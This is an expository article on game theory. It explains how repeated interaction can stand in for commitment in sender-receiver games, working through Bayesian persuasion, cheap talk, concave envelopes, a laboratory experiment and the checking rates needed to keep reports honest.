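# Repeated interaction as a substitute for commitment in sender-receiver games

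## What a sender loses when she cannot bind herself

In game theory, a sender-receiver game is a model of communication between someone who knows a fact and someone who has to act on it. The *sender* (she) observes the fact, called the *state*, and sends a *message*. The *receiver* (he) sees the message but not the state, and chooses an *action* that affects them both. Examples include lobbyists and legislators, prosecutors and judges, and advisers and clients. The sender usually has a stake in the decision and the receiver knows it, so he has to work out how much of her message to believe.

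What the receiver learns depends partly on whether the sender can bind herself. If she can announce a reporting rule and cannot depart from it once she has seen the state, her messages carry whatever information the rule puts into them. Otherwise, she will pick whichever message suits her after seeing the state, and the receiver will expect this. Few people who report to others can bind themselves in this strict sense, but many report to the same person repeatedly, and repetition might partly substitute for a binding promise. The value of that promise determines how much repetition has to make up for, and in simple cases one can compute it exactly.

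### The approval example

An item is either good or bad, with probability 1/2 each. The sender sees which it is and sends a message to the receiver, who then approves or rejects the item.

| | Receiver approves | Receiver rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good item | sender 2, receiver 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bad item | sender 1, receiver −3 | 0, 0 |

The receiver acts on his *posterior belief* $p$, the probability he gives to the item being good after hearing the message. His average payoff from approving is $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, so he approves only if $p$ is at least 3/4. At exactly 3/4 he is indifferent, and by the usual convention he does what the sender prefers. Without information, his belief stays at the prior of 1/2, where his average payoff from approving would be $-1$, so he rejects everything.

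The sender wants approval whatever the item is, though a good item is worth twice as much to her.

### Cheap talk

Suppose first that the sender has promised nothing, that sending a message does not directly affect her payoff, and that the receiver cannot verify what she says. Economists call this *cheap talk*, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis of it in 1982.

Cheap talk achieves nothing in the approval example. The sender gains from approval in either state, so if one message led to approval more often than another, she would never send the other. All the messages she uses must therefore lead to approval equally often. If that frequency were above zero, the receiver would need a belief of at least 3/4 after every message, because he approves only at such beliefs. This is impossible, since his beliefs must average to the prior of 1/2. He therefore never approves,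 and both sides get 0. The simplest play with this outcome is *babbling*, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

Cheap talk does better when interests overlap. In Crawford and Sobel's best-known case, the state is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants his action to equal the state, the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed bias $b$, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and his or her ideal. The sender cannot credibly report the exact number, since she would add $b$ to it if he believed her. She can credibly report whether the number is low or high if the cut-off is $1/2 - 2b$, where she is indifferent between the receiver's two responses. With $b = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both.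 Once $b$ reaches 1/4, the cut-off falls to zero and the only equilibrium is babbling.

The approval example lacks this overlap. A sender with a bad item ranks the two actions the same way as a sender with a good one, so no message can separate the two senders.

### The best binding rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) lets the sender commit, which she cannot do in cheap talk. She publicly chooses a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. The receiver knows the rule and sees the message it produces, and the sender can neither distort nor hide that message.

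If the sender chooses honesty as her rule, the receiver approves the good items and rejects the bad ones, which gives the sender an expected payoff of 1/2 × 2 = 1 and the receiver 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

She can do better by lying a little. Let her report every good item as good, together with a fraction $x$ of the bad ones. The receiver's belief after "good" is then $1/(1+x)$, which stays at 3/4 or above as long as $x$ is at most 1/3. Within that range the payoffs are

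$$\text{sender: } 1 + \tfrac{x}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{receiver: } \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3x}{2}.$$

The sender raises $x$ to 1/3 and gets a payoff of 7/6, while the receiver gets 0. If she raised $x$ any further, his belief after "good" would drop below 3/4, he would stop approving, and she would get nothing.

| Benchmark | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot cheap talk | 0 | 0 |
| Full honesty | 1 | 1/2 |
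| Best binding rule for the sender | 7/6 | 0 |

7/6 is her *commitment payoff*, the most she could earn if she could bind herself in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow's opening example has the same structure. A prosecutor wants convictions, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation fully reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed it and still convicts 60 percent.

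A sender who is free to choose her message after seeing the state loses the whole 7/6. Under the best binding rule, a sender with a bad item must say "good" one time in three and "bad" the other two. But "bad" earns her 0 and "good" earns her 1. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) gives the general condition that a sender who chooses freely can alternate between two messages in the same state only if both earn her the same. Here "good" earns her more, so she says it every time, the receiver's belief after "good" falls back to 1/2, and play returns to (0, 0). A sender with a bad item would abandon full honesty for the same reason.

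### Two envelopes

A geometric method gives the same numbers and also works for problems with many more states and actions. Let $v(p)$ be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief $p$ and acts on it. In the approval example, $v(p)$ is 0 when $p < 3/4$ and $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$ when $p \ge 3/4$.

A reporting rule splits the prior into posterior beliefs, one for each message. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the posteriors must average back to the prior and that, for any split that meets this condition, some rule produces it. So the sender's best payoff is the greatest height she can reach above the prior by averaging points on the graph of $v$. Doing this at every prior traces out the *concave envelope* of $v$, the lowest concave function that never falls below it. Here, the envelope between 0 and 3/4 is the straight line from (0, 0) to (3/4, 7/4). Its height at 1/2 is two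 thirds of 7/4, or 7/6.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no communication game, whatever its rules, gives the sender more than she earns with full commitment. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) extends this bound to a long relationship in which the sender never learns what the receiver did, so repetition can at best bring her payoff back up to the envelope.

The technique came out of the study of repeated games. Forges traces it to work that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did in the late 1960s for the US Disarmament Agency, on the worry that a party who uses secret information also reveals it. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that the equilibria of those games implicitly allow for commitment. Forges disputes this because the informed player in those games chooses every move freely, and each move has to be worth making once he knows the state. They disagree about whether repeated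 play by itself lets the sender commit, and Forges seems to be right that it doesn't.

When the sender has a *state-independent payoff*, one that depends only on the receiver's action, her best cheap-talk payoff is the *quasi-concave envelope* of $v$ at the prior. This is the highest level $s$ such that the prior can be split into posteriors that each give her at least $s$. Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid established this result in 2020, and *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) presents it alongside the concave envelope. With commitment the sender gets the average payoff across her messages, but with cheap talk she gets only the payoff from the worst one, because if one message gave her more she would never send the others.

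The approval example would qualify if the sender got 1 for any approval, instead of 2 for a good item and 1 for a bad one. The concave envelope at the prior of 1/2 would then be 2/3. The quasi-concave envelope would be 0, because any split of that prior includes a posterior at or below 1/2, where the receiver rejects.

In a different example, the quasi-concave envelope is above zero. A broker earns a commission of 2 if her client buys fund A and 1 if he buys fund B. The client buys a fund only if he is at least 3/4 sure that it is the better one, and he starts at 1/2, so without advice he buys nothing. If the broker could commit, she would recommend A whenever A is better and also in a third of the cases where B is better, and would recommend B otherwise. That would earn her 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. With cheap talk, the same recommendations work only if the client, who is indifferent after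 hearing "A", buys A just half the time. Both recommendations then earn her 1 on average, so she has no reason to misreport. Jain describes the gap between the two envelopes as the value of commitment. It is 2/3 for the broker and, by coincidence, the same in the simplified approval example.

### Commitment is not honesty

A sender who can bind herself may choose a rule that misleads the receiver, as the approval example shows. Under the binding rule that is best for her, the receiver gets 0, the same as he would get with no information. Each bad item that she passes off as good raises her payoff by 1 and lowers his by 3, so the sum of their payoffs is 7/6, compared with 3/2 under honesty. The receiver would want her bound to the honest rule, but commitment in the economists' sense lets her pick the rule, and she picks the one that leaves him just willing to act on what she tells him.

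Commitment makes the sender's messages credible without making them always true. When she says "bad", the item is certainly bad. When she says "good", the chance that it is good is three in four, and the receiver knows that figure and acts on it sensibly. He has no false beliefs about her, but he gains nothing.

Weaker commitment can even leave the receiver better off, as an example in Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's paper shows. A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is good or bad with equal probability, and the firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing. If the bank always publishes the report as designed, the leader chooses a partly informative one. The firm then invests 3/2 on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. Now suppose the bank has only a 2/3 chance of withstanding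 the leader's pressure, and otherwise publishes whatever she likes. The firm would no longer trust the partly informative report enough to make the large investment, so the leader has to commission a fully revealing one. Average investment falls to 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is any less independent, the leader can no longer gain from a report, and the firm invests 1, as it would with no report.

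There are other ways to weaken commitment. Under partial commitment, for instance, the sender can change how she reports but not how often she sends each message. Under any form of weakened commitment, a reader concerned with the receiver's payoff has to ask separately how close the sender gets to her commitment payoff and whether the receiver gains when she reaches it.

### A laboratory test

All this assumes that senders find the best rule and that receivers apply Bayes's rule to it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tests in the laboratory whether people behave anything like this.

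The base game resembles the approval example. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. A receiver who reasons correctly guesses red only if he thinks the probability that the ball is red is at least 1/2, and he starts with a probability of 1/3.

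Each round had three stages:

1. The sender publicly chose a reporting rule, by setting how often she would send "red", "blue" or an empty message for each colour of ball.
2. She learned the colour and could privately revise what she would send.
3. The receiver, who saw the original rule but not the revision, made a guess for each message he might get.

The experimenters fixed the probability that the message came from the public rule at 20, 80 or 100 percent, and everybody knew it. This probability is the degree of commitment. At 100 percent there was no revision stage, and the game is Bayesian persuasion. The sender could send any message in half of the treatments, while in the other half her messages were verifiable, meaning that she could withhold the colour but not misstate it. The subjects were 384 New York University undergraduates in 24 sessions. Each kept one role for 25 paid rounds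 and met a new random partner each round.

When the sender can lie, theory predicts that she needs a minimum level of commitment to persuade the receiver. She will say "red" about everything in the revision stage, so if revisions are too common, even a perfectly honest public rule cannot raise the receiver's belief to the level he needs. For the urn, the threshold is a commitment of 1/2. The same formula gives 2/3 for the approval example, where a sender held to her rule less than two-thirds of the time could get nothing approved.

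The clearest evidence comes from the 80 percent treatment, in which the same people chose with and without commitment. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative a rule was by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a hypothetical receiver who makes no mistakes. When senders could lie, the correlation was 0.43 for the public rules and 0.02 for the revisions. Told that the ball was blue, senders dropped much of the honesty they had just announced, as the theory predicts. When messages were verifiable, the revisions were more informative than the public rules, at 0.99 compared with 0.83, also as predicted.

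An earlier version of the paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, reports the averages for all six treatments:

| Degree of commitment | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable messages: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable messages: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

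When senders could lie, commitment raised the amount of information they communicated from zero, but by only about two thirds as much as predicted. Receivers also partly understood the effect of commitment. Their guesses hardly responded to how informative the public rule looked at 20 percent commitment, but responded strongly at 100 percent. They still made many mistakes. Under full commitment, the correlation calculated from their actual guesses rather than ideal ones was 0.22 when senders could lie and 0.68 when they could not.

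The two rows for full commitment should match in theory, but in the data they are 0.34 and 0.77. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to what they call commitment blindness, in which some senders who were bound behaved as though they were not. Such a sender always says "red" if she can lie, which conveys nothing, and reveals everything if she cannot. An aversion to lying would not produce both errors.

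Slides from earlier in the project, also titled *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego 2017), give preliminary figures for fully committed senders. Their best rule was to say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. On average they said it for 74 percent of the red and 44 percent of the blue. At those frequencies, the chance of a red ball after "red" is about 46 percent, just short of what the receiver needs. Many individual senders did persuade, however, because receivers saw each sender's own rule and not the average. The slides also describe an extra treatment in which the receiver needs a belief of 3/4, as in the approval example. The best rule there is to say "red" for every red ball and only one blue ball in six. Informativeness should have risen from 0.50 to 0.79, but it rose from 0.34 to 0.45, which the slides mark as roughly a tie.

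The experiment supports the direction of the theory's predictions much better than their size. People who can bind themselves become more believable, but they capture only part of the commitment payoff. For someone judging a real relationship, a calculation like the one that gives 7/6 is therefore best read as an upper limit. The experiment deliberately did not test repetition. It matched participants at random to imitate a single encounter, and software enforced the senders' commitments.

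### Where the binding promise is supposed to come from

Outside a laboratory, something else has to hold the sender to her rule, and Kamenica and Gentzkow list several candidates. The law may require disclosure, as it requires American prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused. A school can adopt a grading policy, and a drug company must register a trial before enrolling anyone. Sometimes the receiver watches the test. They also write that commitment within organisations may come about "informally through reputation".

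In many relationships, repeated interaction is the only possible source of commitment. No statute or contract fixes how an adviser words her recommendations, so a modeller who assumes she can commit is relying on her having to give advice again. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin list repeated interaction among the sources of commitment power that economists have studied, along with lying costs, verifiable information and mediators. Jain treats it as an open research question with several competing answers.

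The informal argument is that a sender who abuses the receiver's trust today loses his attention tomorrow, but this requires him to notice the abuse. The payoffs in the approval example seem to support the argument, since she gains 1 once by passing off an extra bad item as good and loses up to 7/6 in every later period if the receiver stops listening. However, the best binding rule makes abuse hard to notice. Under that rule she already passes off a third of the bad items as good, so a false "good" does not prove that she broke it, even if the receiver can later check the report. If he can never check, he does not learn that the "good" was false. The sender may also be unable to tell whether the receiver has stopped listening. Jain's examples are a financial adviser who does not find out whether the investor followed her recommendation and a doctor who does not see whether the patient took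 the treatment.

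## Establishing who observes what

Repetition can restrain a sender only if something that she or the receiver sees today affects what they do later. To judge a relationship, one therefore has to find out who sees what. Four questions decide which results apply:

- Does the receiver ever learn the true state?
- Does the sender see what the receiver did?
- Is the receiver long-lived, meaning that the same person keeps deciding and cares about the later decisions?
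- Does the state change between periods, or is it the same fact throughout?

A receiver who learns the state can tell that a report of "good" was false, but he cannot tell from that alone whether the sender's rule allowed it. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* addresses this with a random draw that the sender sees before she reports and that becomes public after the receiver acts. She can let the draw determine when she lies, and if there is no noise, she earns her commitment payoff on average.

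If the receiver never learns the state, much depends on whether the sender sees his actions. A long-lived receiver whose actions she sees risks losing her future advice if he breaks an agreement with her. A receiver whose actions she can't see doesn't face this risk, and one who will be gone next period doesn't care about it, so both do whatever is best for them in the current period.

A changing state helps the receiver because he knows how often each state occurs and can compare the sender's reports with those frequencies. He cannot tell whether a given item was good, but if far fewer than nine items in ten are good, he knows that a sender who calls nine in ten good is lying about many of them. He cannot make this comparison when all the reports are about a single fact.

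Most of the results for a receiver who never learns the state come from three papers. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies a state that keeps changing. *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders* (Margaria and Smolin, 2017) treats senders who care only about the action. *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013) studies a state that never changes.

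| Receiver learns state? | Sender sees actions? | Receiver long-lived? | State | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Changes | Sender can earn her commitment payoff if the random draw behind her message becomes public (*Persuasion for the Long-Run*) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Changes and affects sender's payoff | Honest reporting is possible if sender would not gain by swapping her reports (Renault and colleagues) |
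| No | Yes | Yes | Changes but does not affect sender's payoff | Every feasible and individually rational payoff is possible (Margaria and Smolin) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Never changes | Full revelation is possible if interests overlap enough (Golosov and colleagues), but a sender who always wants the same action reveals nothing useful (Margaria and Smolin) |
| No | Either | No | Changes | Receiver acts only for today, whether or not sender sees him |
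| No | No | Yes | Changes | Sender gets at most her commitment payoff, and whether she reaches it depends on how strictly one defines equilibrium (Jain) |

### What an observed receiver can promise

Suppose the receiver never learns whether an item was good, but the sender sees every decision. Renault and colleagues start from a simple two-period arrangement, and a version of it works in the approval example.

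In odd periods, the sender reports honestly and the receiver follows her report. In even periods, her message is uninformative. If she said "good" in the previous period, he rejects the new item. If she said "bad", a public lottery decides whether he must approve the new item without knowing its quality. Such an approval is worth 3/2 to her on average, so with a discount factor of $\delta$ and a lottery probability of $2/(3\delta)$, the lottery is worth 1 to her in the odd period. She would gain the same amount by calling a bad item good, so she has no reason to lie. If the item is good, she earns 2 by reporting honestly and only 1 by calling it bad.

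Each blind approval the receiver gives as compensation lowers his payoff by 1 on average, so he would rather reject. But the sender would see the rejection and babble from then on, leaving him with 0 in every later period. If he complies, he gets an average of 1/6 from each two-period round, which is 1/2 from the good items he approves minus 1/3 from the blind approvals. The threat of babbling makes him comply if his discount factor is above about 0.92.

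The sender's threat to babble is credible because babbling is itself an equilibrium. If the receiver ignores her messages, she gains nothing by making them informative, and if they are uninformative, he is right to ignore them. This threat also makes the receiver's own threats credible. To punish a sender who has said "good" too often, he may need to reject an item that he thinks is probably good. Rejecting it hurts him too, and he would approve it if nobody could observe his decision. But if the sender can observe it, he would lose all her future advice by approving the item.

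### The theorem for a changing state

Renault and colleagues show that patient players can use the sender's information almost all the time, compared with only half the time in the two-period arrangement. In their model, the sender sees the current state and sends a message, the receiver acts, and only the action becomes public. Neither player observes payoffs. The state follows a Markov chain with finitely many states, so the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Every state must eventually be reachable from every other, so that today's information loses its value in the long run.

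Let $y(s)$ be the receiver's response, possibly random, when the sender reports state $s$. The theorem concerns the average payoffs that result when she reports honestly and he responds with $y$. Patient players can get arbitrarily close to these payoffs in equilibrium if two conditions hold:

1. The receiver gets at least his babbling payoff, which he can always secure by ignoring her.
2. The sender does not gain by permuting her reports. Writing $u_S$ for her payoff and $\phi$ for any rearrangement of the states,

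$$\sum_s u_S(s, y(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s u_S(s, y(\phi(s))).$$

The second condition does not depend on how likely the states are. With two states, a sender who has to keep the overall frequency of her reports right must call good items bad as often as she calls bad items good, so the effects of the two kinds of lie count equally.

The proof divides play into long blocks, in which the receiver acts on each report only about as often as that state normally occurs (a message quota). An honest sender rarely exceeds the quota, so she earns nearly the target payoff. If she strictly prefers honesty to every permutation, any strategy that does as well must also be honest most of the time. The receiver complies because the sender would otherwise babble. The theorem also requires a public lottery and at least one response rule that satisfies both conditions strictly.

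Renault and colleagues also prove a converse. No equilibrium gives payoffs outside this set if the chance of moving to a new state does not depend on the previous state, because the sender could report on an invented sequence of states that no statistical test can distinguish from the real one. States that are independent across periods meet this condition, as does any chain with only two states.

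In the approval example, let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the receiver approves after "good" and after "bad". His condition is $a \ge 3b$. Hers is $2a + b \ge a + 2b$, or $a \ge b$, which follows from his. Under these conditions, her payoff $a + b/2$ reaches its maximum of 7/6 at $a = 1$ and $b = 1/3$. So with enough patience, she can get as close as she likes to her commitment payoff. He approves a third of the bad items even though she tells him which ones are bad, whereas in Bayesian persuasion she conceals that third from him.

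How close she gets depends on the receiver's patience. Approving an item he knows to be bad costs him 3 today, while refusing costs him $(1-3b)/2$ in every later period. He complies if

$$\delta\,\frac{1-3b}{2} \;\ge\; 3(1-\delta),$$

which limits her payoff under this arrangement to $7/6 - (1-\delta)/\delta$. That is about 1.16 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.11 at 0.95. At 6/7 it is 1, the same as under plain honesty, because he is no longer willing to approve any item he knows to be bad. The calculation covers only his temptation, and keeping her honest would cost something more.

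Patience does not help if the sender gains more from approval of bad items than of good ones. Suppose she earned 1 from approval of a good item and 2 from approval of a bad one, like a salesman with a bigger margin on defective stock. Her condition would become $b \ge a$, which is compatible with $a \ge 3b$ only if the receiver never approves anything. By the converse theorem, repetition would achieve nothing at any discount factor.

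The condition can also rule out the receiver's favourite outcome while still allowing some communication. Renault and colleagues give an example with three equally common states. The players agree on the best action in one state. In each of the other two, the sender wants the action that the receiver wants in the other disputed state. The receiver could earn 1 if he knew the state, and he earns 1/3 without any information. If he always took his favourite action for the reported state, the sender would swap her reports of the two disputed states. In equilibrium he can get no more than about 2/3.

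Under the assumption of the converse theorem, the state's persistence does not affect the limit, as long as the state does change. But players need more patience to get close to the limit when the state is more persistent. Meeting more often therefore cannot replace patience, because it gives the state less time to change between meetings.

### A sender who cares only about the action

The theorem does not cover a sender with a state-independent payoff. Swapping her reports never changes how much she earns, so she cannot strictly prefer honesty. Under a quota, she would use up her favourable reports early because she discounts the future, and her messages would carry no information.

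Margaria and Smolin use this indifference to construct an equilibrium. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's actions, the receiver can calculate exactly how much she has earned without knowing any of the states. In the equilibrium, he acts on her reports for a number of periods and then ignores her while he brings her total payoff back to a fixed target. Her total is the same whatever she reports, so she is willing to tell the truth.

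For example, suppose she gets 1 for any approval and the target is 1/2 per period, which is what she would average if he approved exactly the good items. After 100 honest reports, 56 items have turned out to be good, so she has had six approvals too many. He could then approve a quarter of the items blind for the next 24 periods, which (leaving discounting aside) brings her average back to 1/2. If she had called all 100 items good, the correction would have lasted 200 periods. Over a longer run of honest reports, the share of good items tends to be closer to half, and the correction takes up a smaller part of the relationship. When she has had too few approvals, he has to approve extra items blind at a loss to himself, and he does so because she observes his decisions.

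The result is a *folk theorem*, meaning that patient players can approximate "any feasible and individually rational payoff". A payoff pair is *feasible* if some rule for choosing actions would produce it when the receiver knew the state. It is *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as the others cannot prevent that player from getting. For the receiver, this is his babbling payoff. The sender's requirement rules nothing out, because the receiver controls everything she earns. Margaria and Smolin assume that some such payoff gives the receiver strictly more than babbling, since otherwise he would have nothing to lose. Their theorem also allows several senders. In their example, two regional representatives each want a resource regardless of its local value, and a planner can raise his payoff from 1/2 to nearly 3/4 by listening to them.

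A sender whom the theorem covers can earn more than her commitment payoff. Suppose the broker earns 2 on fund A and 1 on fund B, and the client gains 1 from the better fund and loses 3 from the worse one. The binding rule that gives her the commitment payoff of 5/3 leaves him an average gain of 1/3. If she sees his purchases, she can tell him every time which fund is better, on the understanding that he buys A anyway in almost half of the cases where B is better. Her average payoff is then close to 7/4, and he gains just enough to stay in the relationship.

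Margaria and Smolin acknowledge that the folk theorem is fragile. Suppose that the sender gets 1 from approval of a good item and 1.01 from approval of a bad one. The receiver can no longer work out exactly what she has earned, so the theorem for state-dependent payoffs applies instead. She now gains only 0.01 from each pair of reports she swaps, but nothing offsets that gain, so only babbling remains an equilibrium. If the extra 0.01 came from approval of good items instead, nearly all the payoffs in the folk theorem would be possible again.

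### A receiver who follows a fixed rule

Meng (2021), in *On the value of repetition for communication games*, studies a long-lived principal (the receiver here) whose actions depend on the history of the agent's reports and on public random signals. The states are independent across periods, and the model allows general preferences and general sets of states and actions. Meng characterises the set of payoffs possible for both sides as the discount factor approaches 1. The paper also analyses how fast payoffs converge to the frontier of that set when the discount factor is slightly below 1, which matters because real parties are never perfectly patient.

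The paper's first keyword is "dynamic mechanisms". Economists working on mechanism design normally assume that the principal can bind himself to his rule, and Margaria and Smolin describe the related work on linked decisions as making the same assumption. On that reading, Meng's results suit an organisation that must follow its published procedure for handling reports, but not a client who can change his mind. A receiver who is bound to his rule will follow it without the threat of babbling, so it no longer matters whether the sender sees what he does.

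### One decision, or one unchanging fact

In Aumann and Hart (2003), *Long Cheap Talk*, the players can exchange messages for as long as they like, then act only once. The paper shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even if one side is strictly better informed. The setting differs from a repeated relationship because there are no earlier decisions to reward or punish, and no series of states to compare with the reports. Forges explains that the theory of repeated games nevertheless supplies tools for analysing it.

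Neither a single message nor a conversation helps in the approval example, because a sender with a bad item also wants approval and can imitate whatever a sender with a good item would say.

The argument also applies if the same item, whose quality is permanently good or bad, comes up for approval in every period. The sender picks whichever pattern of reports yields the most approvals, whether the item is good or bad. Margaria and Smolin use an example of this kind to show that only babbling is possible, even if the receiver can commit to a rule.

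Repeated decisions can lead the adviser to reveal a fixed fact when the adviser's and client's interests overlap more. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser wants an action slightly above the one that suits the client. Golosov and colleagues repeat this model for finitely many periods with the same state and show that the client can learn the state exactly.

Their introductory example has two periods and an adviser who cares only about the current one. In period one, she names a small group of numbers that contains the state, such as 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 and 1. Each group averages 1/2, so the client chooses 1/2 whichever group she names, and she has no reason to name the wrong one. In period two, she reveals which number in the group is the state. With a bias of $b$, she gains from claiming another number only if it is higher than the true one by less than $2b$. The numbers in a group are at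 least 1/8 apart, so she tells the truth if $b$ is below 1/16.

A patient adviser would cheat in period one by naming a group that contains a number slightly above the true one. To prevent this, Golosov and colleagues have the client take early actions that cancel her gain from naming the wrong group. He would not otherwise choose those actions, so she threatens to babble if he refuses. Their construction therefore also requires her to observe his actions. With fully patient players, it works only when the conflict of interest is small, and only for some horizons and prior beliefs.

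### When neither side learns anything

Now suppose the broker cannot see whether her client follows her advice, and he never finds out which fund was better. The arrangement that earned her almost 7/4 no longer works, because it required him to buy A in many cases where she had told him that B was better. Each time, he could gain 4 by buying B instead without her knowing.

Renault and colleagues prove that hiding the receiver's actions from the sender never adds an equilibrium payoff and can remove some. In one of their examples, the players can each average about 2 if the sender sees the receiver's actions. If she does not, he can raise his own average to about 2½ by replacing one of the agreed actions with one he prefers, so the arrangement cannot be an equilibrium. With independent states, their results still hold if she sees only a noisy signal of his action, provided he sees it too.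 A broker who receives a rough account statement that her client also sees is therefore in a much better position than one who gets no information about what he does.

Without any such signal, the client does what is best for him each day given what he believes, and the most she can earn falls to her commitment payoff of 5/3. They both observe only her past recommendations. She can make her future advice depend on them, and he can count how often she has recommended each fund. But counting restrains her only if he acts on the count. If she has recommended A too often, he would have to ignore a recommendation that he may well believe, and she could not tell whether he had ignored it.

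Whether he would do so depends on how strictly he must pursue his own interest. Jain compares two answers for states that are independent across periods. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which he must do exactly what is best for him after every history. They find that repetition does not raise the payoff of a sender who cares only about the action. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which allows tiny average losses, and finds that this sender can earn her full commitment payoff. The broker gets 1 under perfect Bayesian equilibrium and 5/3 under uniform equilibrium.

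## Keeping reports honest when they can later be checked

The broker's client never learns which fund was better, so he can't tell whether her report was false. A receiver who sometimes learns the truth after acting can punish a false report, most simply by ignoring what the sender says from then on.

### How often the receiver has to check

In the approval example, suppose the sender reports honestly and the receiver approves every item she calls good. If a check ever shows that she called a bad item good, they switch permanently to babbling. Game theorists call such a plan a *trigger strategy*.

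Suppose first that the receiver checks every report. If a sender with a bad item lies, she earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. If she tells the truth, she earns nothing today but an average of 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of $\delta$, those later earnings are worth $\delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \delta/(1-\delta)$ to her now. Telling the truth is at least as good for her as lying if this is at least 1, which requires $\delta$ to be at least 1/2.

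Now suppose he checks only a share $q$ of the reports, picking them at random after she has sent them. A lie escapes with probability $1-q$, and then she keeps her future as well as today's gain. She tells the truth if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 1 + (1-q)\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad q \;\ge\; \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

If the sender never gains from lying once and then reporting honestly, the sender never gains from a longer series of lies either, so it is enough to compare honesty with a single lie.

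| Sender's discount factor | Share of reports to check |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |

The receiver can save some effort by checking only the items the sender calls good, since calling a good item bad would lower her payoff by 2. At a discount factor of 0.95, he then inspects about one item in 38. The same receiver can stay or a new one can arrive each period, as long as the sender and any later receivers see what earlier checks found. If the sender did not know that the receiver had caught her, she would keep reporting honestly, and he would do better to keep listening.

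The required rate depends on how much she has to lose. If a lie gains her $g$ and honesty earns her $h$ per period on average, the condition becomes $q \ge g(1-\delta)/(h\delta)$. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, give the example of a construction firm that wants a mayor to approve its projects. A third of the projects are good, and any approval is worth 1 to the firm, so honesty earns it 1/3 per period on average. Even if every project's quality is revealed, the firm will be honest only if its discount factor is above 3/4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the mayor would have to check 16 percent of the favourable reports instead of 5.3 percent.

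Unusually large stakes are harder to deal with. At a discount factor of 0.95, the approval sender's whole honest future is worth 19 to her. If getting a bad item approved would earn her 20, she will lie about it even if she is certain to lose all her credibility.

### How long to stop listening

The receiver usually doesn't need permanent babbling to deter lies. If he checks every report and the sender's discount factor is 0.95, she loses 0.95 when he ignores her for one period, which is slightly too little to deter a lie. Two periods are enough. If he checks one report in ten, he has to ignore her for 15 periods after each lie he finds. The punishment has to last forever only when he checks at close to the minimum rate of 5.3 percent.

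Shorter punishments matter when checks can be wrong. Suppose the receiver checks every report, but each check has a 10 percent chance of getting the item's quality wrong. An honest sender then appears to have lied in 5 percent of periods, so a permanent punishment would end an honest relationship after about 20 periods on average.

Even the shortest adequate punishment costs something. If a check is correct with probability $p$, the punishment has to cost her $1/p$ to cancel the gain from a lie. An honest sender pays that price whenever a check misreads a good item, which lowers her average payoff from 1 to

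$$1 - \frac{1-p}{2p}.$$

That is about 0.94 when checks are 90 percent accurate and 0.83 when they are 75 percent accurate. The same calculation appears in *Persuasion for the Long-Run* for an online seller whose customers leave unreliable reviews. The customers know that a seller who follows the equilibrium never lies, so every bad review must be a mistake. They have to punish her for bad reviews anyway, because she would start lying if they didn't.

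### Why perfect checks do not restore the commitment payoff

The trigger strategy gives the sender 1, her payoff from full honesty. She cannot reach her commitment payoff of 7/6, even if she is patient and the receiver checks every report. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and Eric Maskin showed why in 1990 for repeated games of this general kind.

To earn 7/6, the sender has to randomize between the two messages when the item is bad, so both must be worth the same to her. Saying "good" earns her 1 more today, so it must lower the present value of her future earnings by 1. The receivers therefore have to punish the lies that the plan requires, and the punishment cancels what she gains from them.

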